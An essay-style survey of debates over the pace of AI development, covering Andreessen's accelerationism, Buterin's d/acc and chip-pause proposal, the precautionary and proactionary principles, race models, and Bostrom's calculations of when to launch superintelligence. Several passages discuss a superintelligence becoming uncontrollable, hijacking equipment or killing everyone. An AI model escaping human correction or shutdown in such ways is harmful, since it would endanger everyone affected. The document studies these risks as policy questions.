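In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) connects the manifesto to Andreessen's work as a venture capitalist. Venture capitalists invest in products that don't exist yet, so they gain when other people believe in those products. A promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date can attract money for years, because nobody can show that it has failed. This financial interest is a reason to check an investor's claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Belsunces Gonçalves also groups the promoters of AGI together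 as free-market radicals and longtermists. That description fits Andreessen poorly, because he treats talk of existential risk as an enemy.

Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which he and his co-founder answer questions about it. He has also gained allies in government. *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopaedia article, cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires led him to switch to Donald Trump's campaign. Trump's administration has since refused to slow AI down. O'Neill and colleagues still count effective accelerationism among the influences on AI development in 2026.

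### The argument from lives lost

Andreessen's most serious accusation is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and he calls deaths that result from delaying it "a form of murder".

Many moral philosophers distinguish killing someone from failing to save them. A man who walks past a drowning child does something terrible, but he is not a murderer. An engineer who could have built a life-saving AI and chose to teach instead has at worst failed to save people. Andreessen can reply that those who want a slowdown also stop other people from helping. We would judge the man much more harshly if he held back a lifeguard while the child drowned. This is a fair reply, but it applies to governments that restrict AI, not to engineers who resign.

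But we would also want to know why the man held the lifeguard back. If the lifeguard was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers, a man who took the keys to protect them would not be a murderer, even if the child drowned. People who want to slow AI down believe that rushing ahead with it would put others in similar danger. They may be wrong, and many people could die as a result, but that would be an honest mistake, not murder. Andreessen can call them murderers only if he assumes that the danger isn't real, which is what they dispute.

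The accusation also applies to too many people. If keeping a life-saving technology from existing is murder, then an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine looks guilty too.

Haste can also kill. In April 1955 the American government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it worked. Some batches made by Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which set off infections that paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials suspended the programme, tightened the safety tests and started again within weeks. Andreessen could rightly point out that polio was paralysing thousands of Americans every year, so a long delay would have been much worse than the accident. We therefore have to count the deaths from both haste and delay. With AI, those who fear extinction count everyone alive among the possible deaths from haste, so the comparison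 depends heavily on the odds. Bostrom has worked out at what odds the gamble would be worth taking.

The argument also doesn't support speeding up every kind of AI. A program that spots tumours doesn't need to run companies or design its own successor, so a government could speed up its development while slowing down more dangerous systems. An accelerationist might answer that the best medical researcher will be a general AI that can do almost anything. If so, medical AI will be hard to separate from the dangerous kind, and some people will die because of caution. But accelerationists would have to show that general AI is needed for each cause of death they cite. That is more plausible for ageing than for car crashes, which narrower systems could help prevent.

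### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023 that people should speed up some technologies in preference to others. He called this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He favours technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, as long as they don't give one authority power over everyone else. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, updates the proposal and adds more examples. They fall into four areas:

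| Area | Some threats | Technologies to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, broken supply chains | Solar power, batteries, infrastructure that works locally |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, early detection, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Secure hardware, software with mathematical proofs that it works |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Prediction markets, fact-checks that win approval across political divides |

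Buterin cares about the balance between offence and defence partly because he thinks freedom depends on it. The Swiss could govern themselves for centuries in part because mountains are hard to invade. Where attack is easy, frightened people look for a strong protector, and a protector strong enough to keep attackers out may also be able to stay in power permanently.

He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. To add some numbers of our own, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters cut this to 1.8. Pocket devices then detect the virus, and 60 per cent of infected people stay at home and infect nobody. The average falls to 0.72, so each round of infection is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies away without anyone forcing the other 40 per cent to do anything.

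Defensive technology needs funding. Some defensive products can make money, and 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme that paid founders' living costs for twelve weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. But an air filter also protects visitors who never paid for it, so the market will supply too few. Buterin has long promoted a remedy called quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of people's donations and squares the result. A project that gets $1 from each of 100 people receives $10,000, with a central fund making up the difference, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only $100. This favours projects with wide support and doesn't require a planner to decide what is valuable, though Buterin reports the complaint that it turns into a popularity contest.

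Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that technology has done far more good than harm, that even a decade of delay is enormously damaging, and that drug regulators give too little weight to people who die waiting. But he also agrees with their opponents that AI is different from earlier inventions, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours and might kill everyone. He also doesn't trust profit to steer it. He argues that people repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city smog through deliberate effort, not because a techno-capital machine did it for them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), credits him with combining ideas that people often think are in tension.

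### If there isn't time

AI safety researchers raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They pointed out that AI might not give people decades to react, whereas smog and the ozone hole did. His defences could work if powerful AI is fifty years away, but AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In 2025 he therefore considered what regulation he would support if AI advanced that quickly.

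Buterin would start with legal liability for harm, which could fall on AI's users, providers and developers. He would also consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that every hospital and power company would have a reason to fix its security. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and Buterin admits that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster.

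If Buterin became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip, so the bodies could not shut down only their rivals' chips. He calls this a stopgap because in five years a laptop may be able to do what now takes a supercomputer.

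This is a surprising plan for an advocate of decentralisation. Because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The design prevents favouritism, but a body could still blackmail others by threatening to withhold its signature.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the deeper problem that physics itself may favour attack. Gunpowder can blow open metal locks, and countries have mostly protected themselves by threatening to strike back rather than by making themselves impossible to hit. Encryption is an exception, since adding one digit to a secret binary key takes almost no effort but doubles the work of anyone trying to guess it. But an attacker can choose where to attack, and a city with perfect encryption and no air filters is still vulnerable to an airborne virus. Buterin's defences therefore have to be good in every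 area at once, because a hostile superintelligence would need only one gap.

Buterin doesn't expect defences to be enough in the long run. He thinks a world run by friendly superintelligences would leave humans as something like pets. He hopes we will instead merge our minds with machines, first through better tools and then through implants that connect brains to computers. He doubts that ordinary humans could stay in control of superintelligent machines, because societies that kept humans in charge would lose to societies that didn't. But the same competition would continue after the merger, and it would favour minds that relied less on their slower human part.

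## The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle

Andreessen and Buterin disagree about AI partly because they disagree about whether haste or delay would do more harm. Regulators have faced the same problem for decades with chemicals, drugs and crops, and those disputes produced two general rules for acting before the facts are known. The precautionary principle, which is a family of rules, allows restraint when the possible harm is serious, even if no one has proven it. The proactionary principle protects the freedom to innovate and considers the losses that restraint causes.

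### Jonas on the duty that there be a humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave an ambitious defence of precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought older moral theories had dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries because people could do little to affect anyone else. A medieval farmer could ruin his own field but not the climate. Jonas argued that because people can now end the human future, they must act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

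This means that there must be human beings in future and that their lives must still be recognisably human, so surviving as the well-fed pets of machines would not be enough. Jonas thought we owe it to the idea of humanity that creatures capable of responsibility go on existing. He didn't think we owe existence to future people themselves, since people who never exist can't complain. Anyone who thinks every duty is a duty to somebody will find a duty to an idea hard to accept, and a successionist could add that a conscious machine might be capable of responsibility too.

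Jonas also held that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, the bad forecast should take priority over the good one. One reason was that evolution can tolerate mistakes because its changes are small, while technology makes huge changes. Another was that technologies gather momentum, so people are freer to refuse the first step than the second. Above all, he thought nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to escape destruction, but not merely to make life better, because humanity can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. By this reasoning, a government could take a terrible risk with AI to stop an asteroid, but not to end ageing.

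One version of the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces to Jonas, gives more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that this would distort people's beliefs about the world. That is a good objection to a rule about what to believe, but Jonas's version also works as a rule about what to do. For example, a ship's captain can believe a storm has only a one in ten chance of arriving and still stay in harbour.

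### Who has to prove what

In 1992 the governments that met in Rio de Janeiro declared that, when the environment faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect it. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger wording at a conference called Wingspread. They said people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent, rather than the public, "should bear the burden of proof".

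Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent, and one study of rats finds tumours while two others don't. Under the Rio wording, officials can't put off a restriction merely because the science is unsettled, but they may decide that it would cost too much. Under the Wingspread wording, they should act, and the factory has to show that the solvent is safe. The difference matters most if nobody ever runs another study, because under the Wingspread wording the factory then loses for lack of proof.

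Under the Rio wording, a minister could not refuse to regulate AI merely because nobody had proven that it could kill everyone. Pinker could accept that. The Wingspread wording would be a much bigger change, because a company would have to show that its next model was safe before building it.

### More's rival principle

Max More's *The Proactionary Principle*, a 2004 draft, put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict new technology. More had co-founded the Extropy Institute, which held a summit that year on threats to technological progress. He complained that people who invoke precaution imagine the worst about new technologies while assuming that restraint does no harm. He argued that if earlier generations had done this, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. Econlib (2007) identifies the underlying idea as opportunity cost, meaning that progress people never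 see because someone prevented it is as much a loss as the damage they do see.

The proactionary principle is based on the extropian view of progress. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as "the extent of a system’s intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and extropians want to increase it. Because the capacity for improvement is part of what they value, they see no end point to progress, and More calls stagnation neither realistic nor worthy. He also thinks people learn by acting, so a government that forbids an experiment also prevents people from learning from it.

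A fuller version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), has ten clauses. These matter most for AI:

- People who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof.
- Decision makers should consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by giving the technology up.
- They should listen to everyone whom the decision might affect.
- They should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, and treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones.
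- They should consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and should discount harms to which people could adapt.
- They should give priority to immediate threats over distant ones, and to irreversible harms over passing ones.
- They should set a date for reconsidering the decision.

The two principles overlap further than More suggests. He quotes the Wingspread statement but leaves out its last two sentences, which require an open process that includes the people affected and examines all the alternatives, "including no action". His own principle includes nearly the same requirements, and the two differ mainly on the burden of proof.

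More's clauses favour different decisions about superintelligence. Cancer is a known and immediate threat and a machine takeover is a hypothetical one, which favours building. But extinction is irreversible, and nobody would be left to adapt to it or to reconsider the decision on the appointed date. The clause about significant probability doesn't clearly favour building either. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. An airline would not ignore a one in a thousand chance that its next flight will crash. Many AI researchers in the survey Alexander cites put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at one in ten or more. A government that followed More's principle could therefore restrict AI if supporters of the restriction made the case for it.

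More himself emphasises the danger of excessive caution. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he told a panel that included Yudkowsky that such caution carries its own existential danger. In *The rise of AI*, a reply to an earlier essay by More, Wood (2023) objects that More seems to offer only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry for the sake of its benefits. More's own principle supports this objection, since under it decision makers should consider every reasonable alternative.

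### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including restraint. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but banning them might leave people hungry, so the principle rules out both growing them and banning them. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time. Similarly, building advanced AI might kill everyone, while refusing to build it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured. Applying the Wingspread wording to both dangers would require precautions against building AI and against not building it.

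Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes a dilemma. Weak versions of the principle seem trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while strong versions contradict themselves. Some defenders reply that we should ignore any danger with too little evidence. Steel answers that this doesn't help when there is enough evidence for the dangers on both sides.

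Other defenders say that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel replies that regulation is also an act and can cause harm. This is a good answer to a government that wants to restrict AI, but a company doesn't harm anyone by declining to train a model, so it can still appeal to the duty not to cause harm.

### Gardiner's conditions

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by limiting when it applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following this rule is often foolish. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

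John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, agreed that it is usually a bad rule but thought that it made sense in special conditions. Gardiner adapted those conditions:

1. People don't know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to an outcome that they can't accept.
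4. The threat is realistic.

He gives insurance as an everyday example. A family that insures its house pays a little every year so that a fire can't ruin them financially.

The table below applies maximin to superintelligence. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Current methods would give a controllable superintelligence | They would give an uncontrollable one |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100: cures and wealth soon | 0: everyone dies |
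| Wait | 60: the same benefits, but later | 50: life goes on without it for a long time |

The worst outcome of building is 0 and the worst outcome of waiting is 50, so the maximin choice is to wait. Changing the 100 to 1,000 wouldn't alter this, because the choice depends only on the worst outcome of each option.

Some theorists prefer minimax regret, a rule that selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. If current methods would work, waiting falls short by 40. If they wouldn't, building falls short by 50, so under this rule we should also wait. But if we raise the payoff from building with methods that work from 100 to 120, waiting could fall short by 60, and we should build. Maximin avoids this dependence on the size of the benefits only by assuming that they don't matter, which is why Gardiner needs his second condition.

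### Do the conditions hold for superintelligence?

The first condition seems to hold, because informed people disagree widely about the odds. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports the AI safety researcher David Krueger's view that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Pinker dismisses such numbers as moods. If he is right, nobody knows the odds, which helps the case for precaution, because Gardiner recommends maximin when the odds are unknown.

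Someone who thinks we do know the odds could also be cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown odds from giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose current methods have a 70 per cent chance of working. On average, building then scores 70 and waiting 57. But a cautious person might start from each option's worst outcome and count the 70 per cent chance of doing better as only 49 per cent. For her, building scores 49 and waiting about 55. Such caution seems especially reasonable when we are choosing for strangers whose attitudes to risk we don't know, just as a host who doesn't know her guests' tastes serves the chilli sauce separately.

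The fourth condition is harder to apply than to state. Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this field seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility of harm. Pinker could object that most of the doom scenarios don't meet this condition, since he calls them preposterous. But the philosopher David Resnik's test for plausibility requires only that there be scientific arguments for a threat, such as analogies or precedents, so a very unlikely threat can pass it. Häggström's argument that a machine smarter than us could have harmful goals appears to pass that test, though a critic could still refute one of its premises.

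The third condition holds for nearly everyone, because hardly anyone would accept the death of all human beings, though a few of Faggella's guests might accept it if the machines were good enough.

The remaining condition, the second, is the most doubtful of the four. A healthy woman of 20 may not much mind whether AI cures cancer in 2040 or 2060, but a woman of 80 who has cancer now will not live to benefit from the later cure, and could lose the rest of her life if we wait. On a person-affecting view, losses like hers count heavily against waiting, and Bostrom has tried to calculate when they would justify the risk.

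The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, the older woman's death would be a terrible loss, but preventing it wouldn't justify risking everyone else's life. It is hard to say how much risk is too much, since most of us accept a tiny chance of death for a day at the beach. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that earlier proofs of conflict between precaution and other standards of rational choice extend to cases where we don't know the odds or can't compare the values. A defender who appeals to outcomes that nothing can outweigh still has to decide which of those standards to give up.

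### Waiting while others build

Rawls imagined a single person choosing between two clear options. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that climate policy has no single decision maker, that its options are poorly defined and that its precautions carry serious risks. The same is true of AI. "Wait" could mean six months or a century, and no company can make its rivals wait. If they go ahead, the worst outcome of waiting is also that everyone dies. The 50 in the table then becomes 0, and maximin no longer favours either option.

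Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse disaster would not even slow such a race down. In a stripped-down version of his model, two companies compete, the winner gets V and the loser gets S. There is a chance p of a catastrophe that costs each of them D, whoever causes it. Their average results are:

first = (1 − p)V − pD

second = (1 − p)S − pD

The advantage of coming first is (1 − p)(V − S), which does not depend on D. If p is 30 per cent, V is 100, S is 0 and D is 1,000, coming first is worth −230 and coming second is worth −300. Each company therefore rushes even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from holding back.

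The cancellation holds only if one company's restraint doesn't reduce the danger. Suppose one company's stopping would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 25 per cent, perhaps because the other would then feel able to test its system longer. If D is 2,000, coming first is worth −530 and coming second is worth −500, so stopping is better. Tan has shown why an isolated company may see little reason to stop, but a company can't assume it is in that position. He also thinks governments could change the incentives by making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's prize.

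### Steel on proportionality

Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution imposes very little burden and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nobody needs a special principle to justify it. He prefers an adjustable rule, in which the strength of the precaution depends on how plausible and how severe the threat is. He calls this proportionality and divides it into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less burdensome ones.

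One version of the precautionary principle for AI is that people should stop an activity if there is a credible scientific argument that it could cause human extinction, and not resume it until someone has answered the argument. This would forbid building superintelligence with current methods. It would also forbid waiting, but only if waiting could cause extinction, as More's remark about the existential danger of caution might suggest.

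Natural disasters give little reason to think so. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If they had faced a one in 10,000 chance of natural extinction every year, their chance of lasting this long would have been about one in ten trillion. (This reasoning is imperfect, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out.) Nuclear war and engineered diseases are harder to dismiss, but a superintelligence could make them either more or less likely. A pause of some years therefore seems to pass the consistency test, though a war between nuclear powers to enforce the pause might not. Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate that precaution can't justify an action if no version of the principle consistently recommends it.

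Deaths from curable diseases during the pause would still count under the efficiency criterion. A government would have to choose the restriction that led to the fewest deaths, which is a further reason to exempt narrow medical programs.

This answers Sunstein's charge of contradiction, but only because extinction is the harm that triggers the rule. A critic could choose millions of preventable deaths as the trigger and then use the same rule to argue against the pause. Jonas at least has a reason for treating extinction differently, which is that a society that gets a medicine 20 years late can still recover from the deaths and treat later generations, while nobody would be left to recover from extinction.

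### The horseshoe crab's record

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) defends precaution about AGI without assuming that it would be misaligned. He questions whether general intelligence has helped our species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Fossils from the mass extinctions suggest that a small body and a varied diet helped animals survive, but don't show that intelligence did. One study found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young. Humans have also invented several ways to destroy themselves, and Klotz fears that even an aligned AGI would inherit this tendency. He concludes that AGI's proponents should have to show that they can manage the risks.

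The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks, because they are a group of species, most of which have died out, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Our own ancestors also go back just as far as theirs. Klotz admits that long survival isn't the only measure of success and that his evidence is only suggestive. He takes seriously the objection that intelligence can prevent extinctions, though he calls it speculative. NASA took a step toward such prevention in 2022, when it changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

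A better part of Klotz's argument does not depend on the crabs. Any mind that can solve problems of every kind can also create new dangers faster than it learns to control them, as people did with nuclear weapons. An aligned AGI that gave its users whatever they asked for might well do the same. This supports his conclusion about the burden of proof, but the wording he cites as the precautionary principle's strongest is close to the Rio Declaration's, which does not specify who bears that burden. He needs wording closer to the Wingspread Statement's, which does.

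### What a developer would have to show

The precautionary principle seems to survive these objections if it applies Wingspread's burden of proof only to credible threats of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and limits the response by Steel's two requirements. A superintelligence could be such a threat, because we may not get a second attempt if the first goes badly. For other technologies, More's burden of proof is often better. If a photo-sharing app turns out badly, its users can delete it, so the people who want to ban it in advance should have to explain why.

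This would require a developer, before training a much more capable system, to give evidence that people could still correct it or shut it down, and to let outside experts check that evidence. It wouldn't require proof that the system could do no harm, which nobody can give for even a simple device like a kettle. The developer would have to look for a safer way to get the same benefits. If the evidence fell short, it would have to stop and set a date to reconsider. The last two demands come from More's own list, so he could hardly object to them.

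A developer couldn't meet this burden by pointing out that its rivals would build the system anyway, because that isn't evidence that the system is safe. It might instead argue that disaster is less likely if it keeps competing than if it quits. That could be true, but it is also a claim about safety, so the developer would have to support it with evidence that outsiders could check.

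## Bostrom's calculations: when the gamble is worth taking

Nick Bostrom has calculated whether delaying advanced technology is worthwhile under both views about whose lives count. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that people should accept enormous delays to make the future slightly safer. In 2026 he still did not consider the technology safe, but counting only people already alive, he concluded that in many cases they should build superintelligence within a few years, even if it might well kill them all.

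### The cost of delay in "Astronomical Waste"

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom asked how many people could live if our descendants settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed about 10 trillion stars, with room for 10 billion people around each, which makes 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means that tens of trillions of people who could have lived never exist. Bostrom gives the round figure of 100 trillion.

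Bostrom took this as an argument for caution rather than haste, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. If our descendants could use these galaxies for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

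Ten years later, Bostrom made a similar calculation that counted only people on Earth. If a billion people can live here at a time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point then saves 100 million lives on average. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls that this conclusion also made him extremely uneasy, because politicians might take it literally.

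"Astronomical Waste" also briefly discussed the person-affecting view. Bostrom pointed out that about 150,000 people died every day without the technology that might have saved them, and said that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he still ended by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". His new paper is about the person-affecting perspective, so his emphasis has changed more than his reasoning.

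### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts down the gun can go home in perfect health. He thinks we are more like a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but can expect to live only a few months without it. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

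The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity as a whole. If the patient's operation fails, his children can still grow up, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong would kill them too. Humanity also doesn't have a fatal illness, since new people replace those who die. The patient can also refuse the operation, which matters to people who think the public must consent to the risk. Bostrom knows that his comparison depends on the person-affecting view, which he adopts for the whole paper. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds matter morally.

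His first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. If someone has the same chance m of dying every year, she can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m0 be that chance without superintelligence and m1 the chance after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is in each case. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises her quality-adjusted life expectancy when

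(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which we can rearrange as

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If life is equally good either way, the launch raises life expectancy whenever the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If new medicine only raised the 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if each year of life also became twice as good.

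Even the limit of 33 per cent is well above the 10 per cent risk that many AI researchers report, and roughly equal to the top of Scott Alexander's range. But the 97 per cent limit should make us suspicious of life expectancy as a guide. Suppose a woman with 40 years left could play Russian roulette with bullets in five of the six chambers, and would live 1,400 more years if she survived. Playing would raise her life expectancy from 40 years to about 233, a sixth of 1,400, but most people would still refuse.

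This model also gives her only two options, now or never. A more useful question is how long to wait.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that a launch today would cause catastrophe with probability p0 and that safety research cuts this risk by a fixed fraction each year. If people launch after t years, their life expectancy is

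E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first part is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it works, times the 1,400 years that follow. The rate r is the continuous version of the yearly fall in risk, so a fall of 10 per cent a year makes r about 0.105.

In one case, people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch and 0.07 per cent afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

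| Years before launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance that launch works | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% | 62% |
| 9.4 | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| 15 | 69% | 90% | 62% |
| 30 | 47% | 98% | 46% |

Launching today gives people an even chance of a very long life. Waiting improves their odds for a while, but after 30 years more than half of them have died of other causes.

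Another year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of dying first. As a rough rule, people should therefore wait as long as the risk of catastrophe falls by more than 2.5 percentage points a year, which in this case means about seven years. The rough rule stops a little too soon, because someone who dies while waiting misses the long life only if the launch would have worked. With an 81 per cent chance of success, the yearly cost of waiting is nearer 2 points than 2.5. Bostrom's exact formula, from an appendix, is

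t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

Putting in the numbers gives a delay of 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table of results. By then the risk of catastrophe has fallen to just under 19 per cent. Life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, though about a fifth of the people now alive will have died before the launch.

The same table, in the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives much shorter waits in other cases. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, people should wait eight months, and if it is only 5 per cent, they should launch at once. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon finished. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting achieves little. (One entry seems to be a slip. For an initial risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table repeats the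 14.3 years from the neighbouring column, but the formula gives about 31.)

The worked case assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This gives people an average of 40 more years, but real people mostly die late in those 40 years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population each year. At that rate, the formula has people in the worked case wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 per cent. The right answer lies between 9 and 20 years, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. A more realistic pattern of deaths still strengthens the case for caution on Bostrom's own moral view.

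The formula also gives a different answer on the impersonal view, where the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, not that individuals die in the meantime. If nuclear war and other dangers have a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, the wait in the worked case grows to about 38 years and the risk at launch falls to about 1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared dangers in this way and was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that people who valued only their own survival would accept even higher risks.

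### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. This is what happens to the worked case:

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for 3 per cent less each year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, and extra years add less and less value | 8.4 years | 21% |

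Discounting the future makes people more cautious at first, because most of the 1,400 years are far away and the risk of sudden death is near. But if life after the launch would be much better, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait, because impatient people want that life sooner.

The prospect of a better life after launch raises the risk worth accepting only up to a point, because it also makes surviving to enjoy that life more important. In the worked case with discounting, even someone who expected an infinitely good life should wait if the initial risk is above about 34 per cent.

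The last row allows for concave utility, where each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He borrows a formula from health economics in which the value of a life of x years is proportional to x^0.74. Someone with 40 years left who followed this formula would refuse that coin flip, but would accept one between immediate death and 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse that too. The studies behind the formula presumably covered lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how people value 1,400 years. Someone who followed maximin would go further and ignore the odds.

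Bostrom says that none of these changes overturns the basic result. That is fair for the worked case, but much less so when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, an immediate launch is best under the first set of assumptions. Discounting changes this to a wait of 29 years. Doubling the quality of life after launch brings back an immediate launch, and concave utility then makes the wait 4.4 years. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, so we can't tell whether the stable or the unstable results apply to us.

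### Giving priority to the worse off

Many writers on public policy think the same benefit matters more when it goes to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this priority favours an earlier launch. Someone poor or in constant pain has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it works. Someone old or very ill may not live to see a later, safer attempt. People in poor countries also have less time to wait, he thinks, because being younger on average does not fully make up for their shorter lives.

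The best launch date can be very different for people of different ages. A healthy woman of 20 has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year. If her risk stayed that low, she would have a 1.4 per cent chance of dying during a 20-year wait, which in the worked case would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. A man of 90 would probably die before the 20 years were over.

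Someone might answer that the man has already had his fair share of life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, on which living past about 70 adds little value, and he admits that it would favour a much longer wait. But he thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. Even now, old people often value their lives highly. In one study, over two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over said they would give up no more than a month of their next year in exchange for excellent health.

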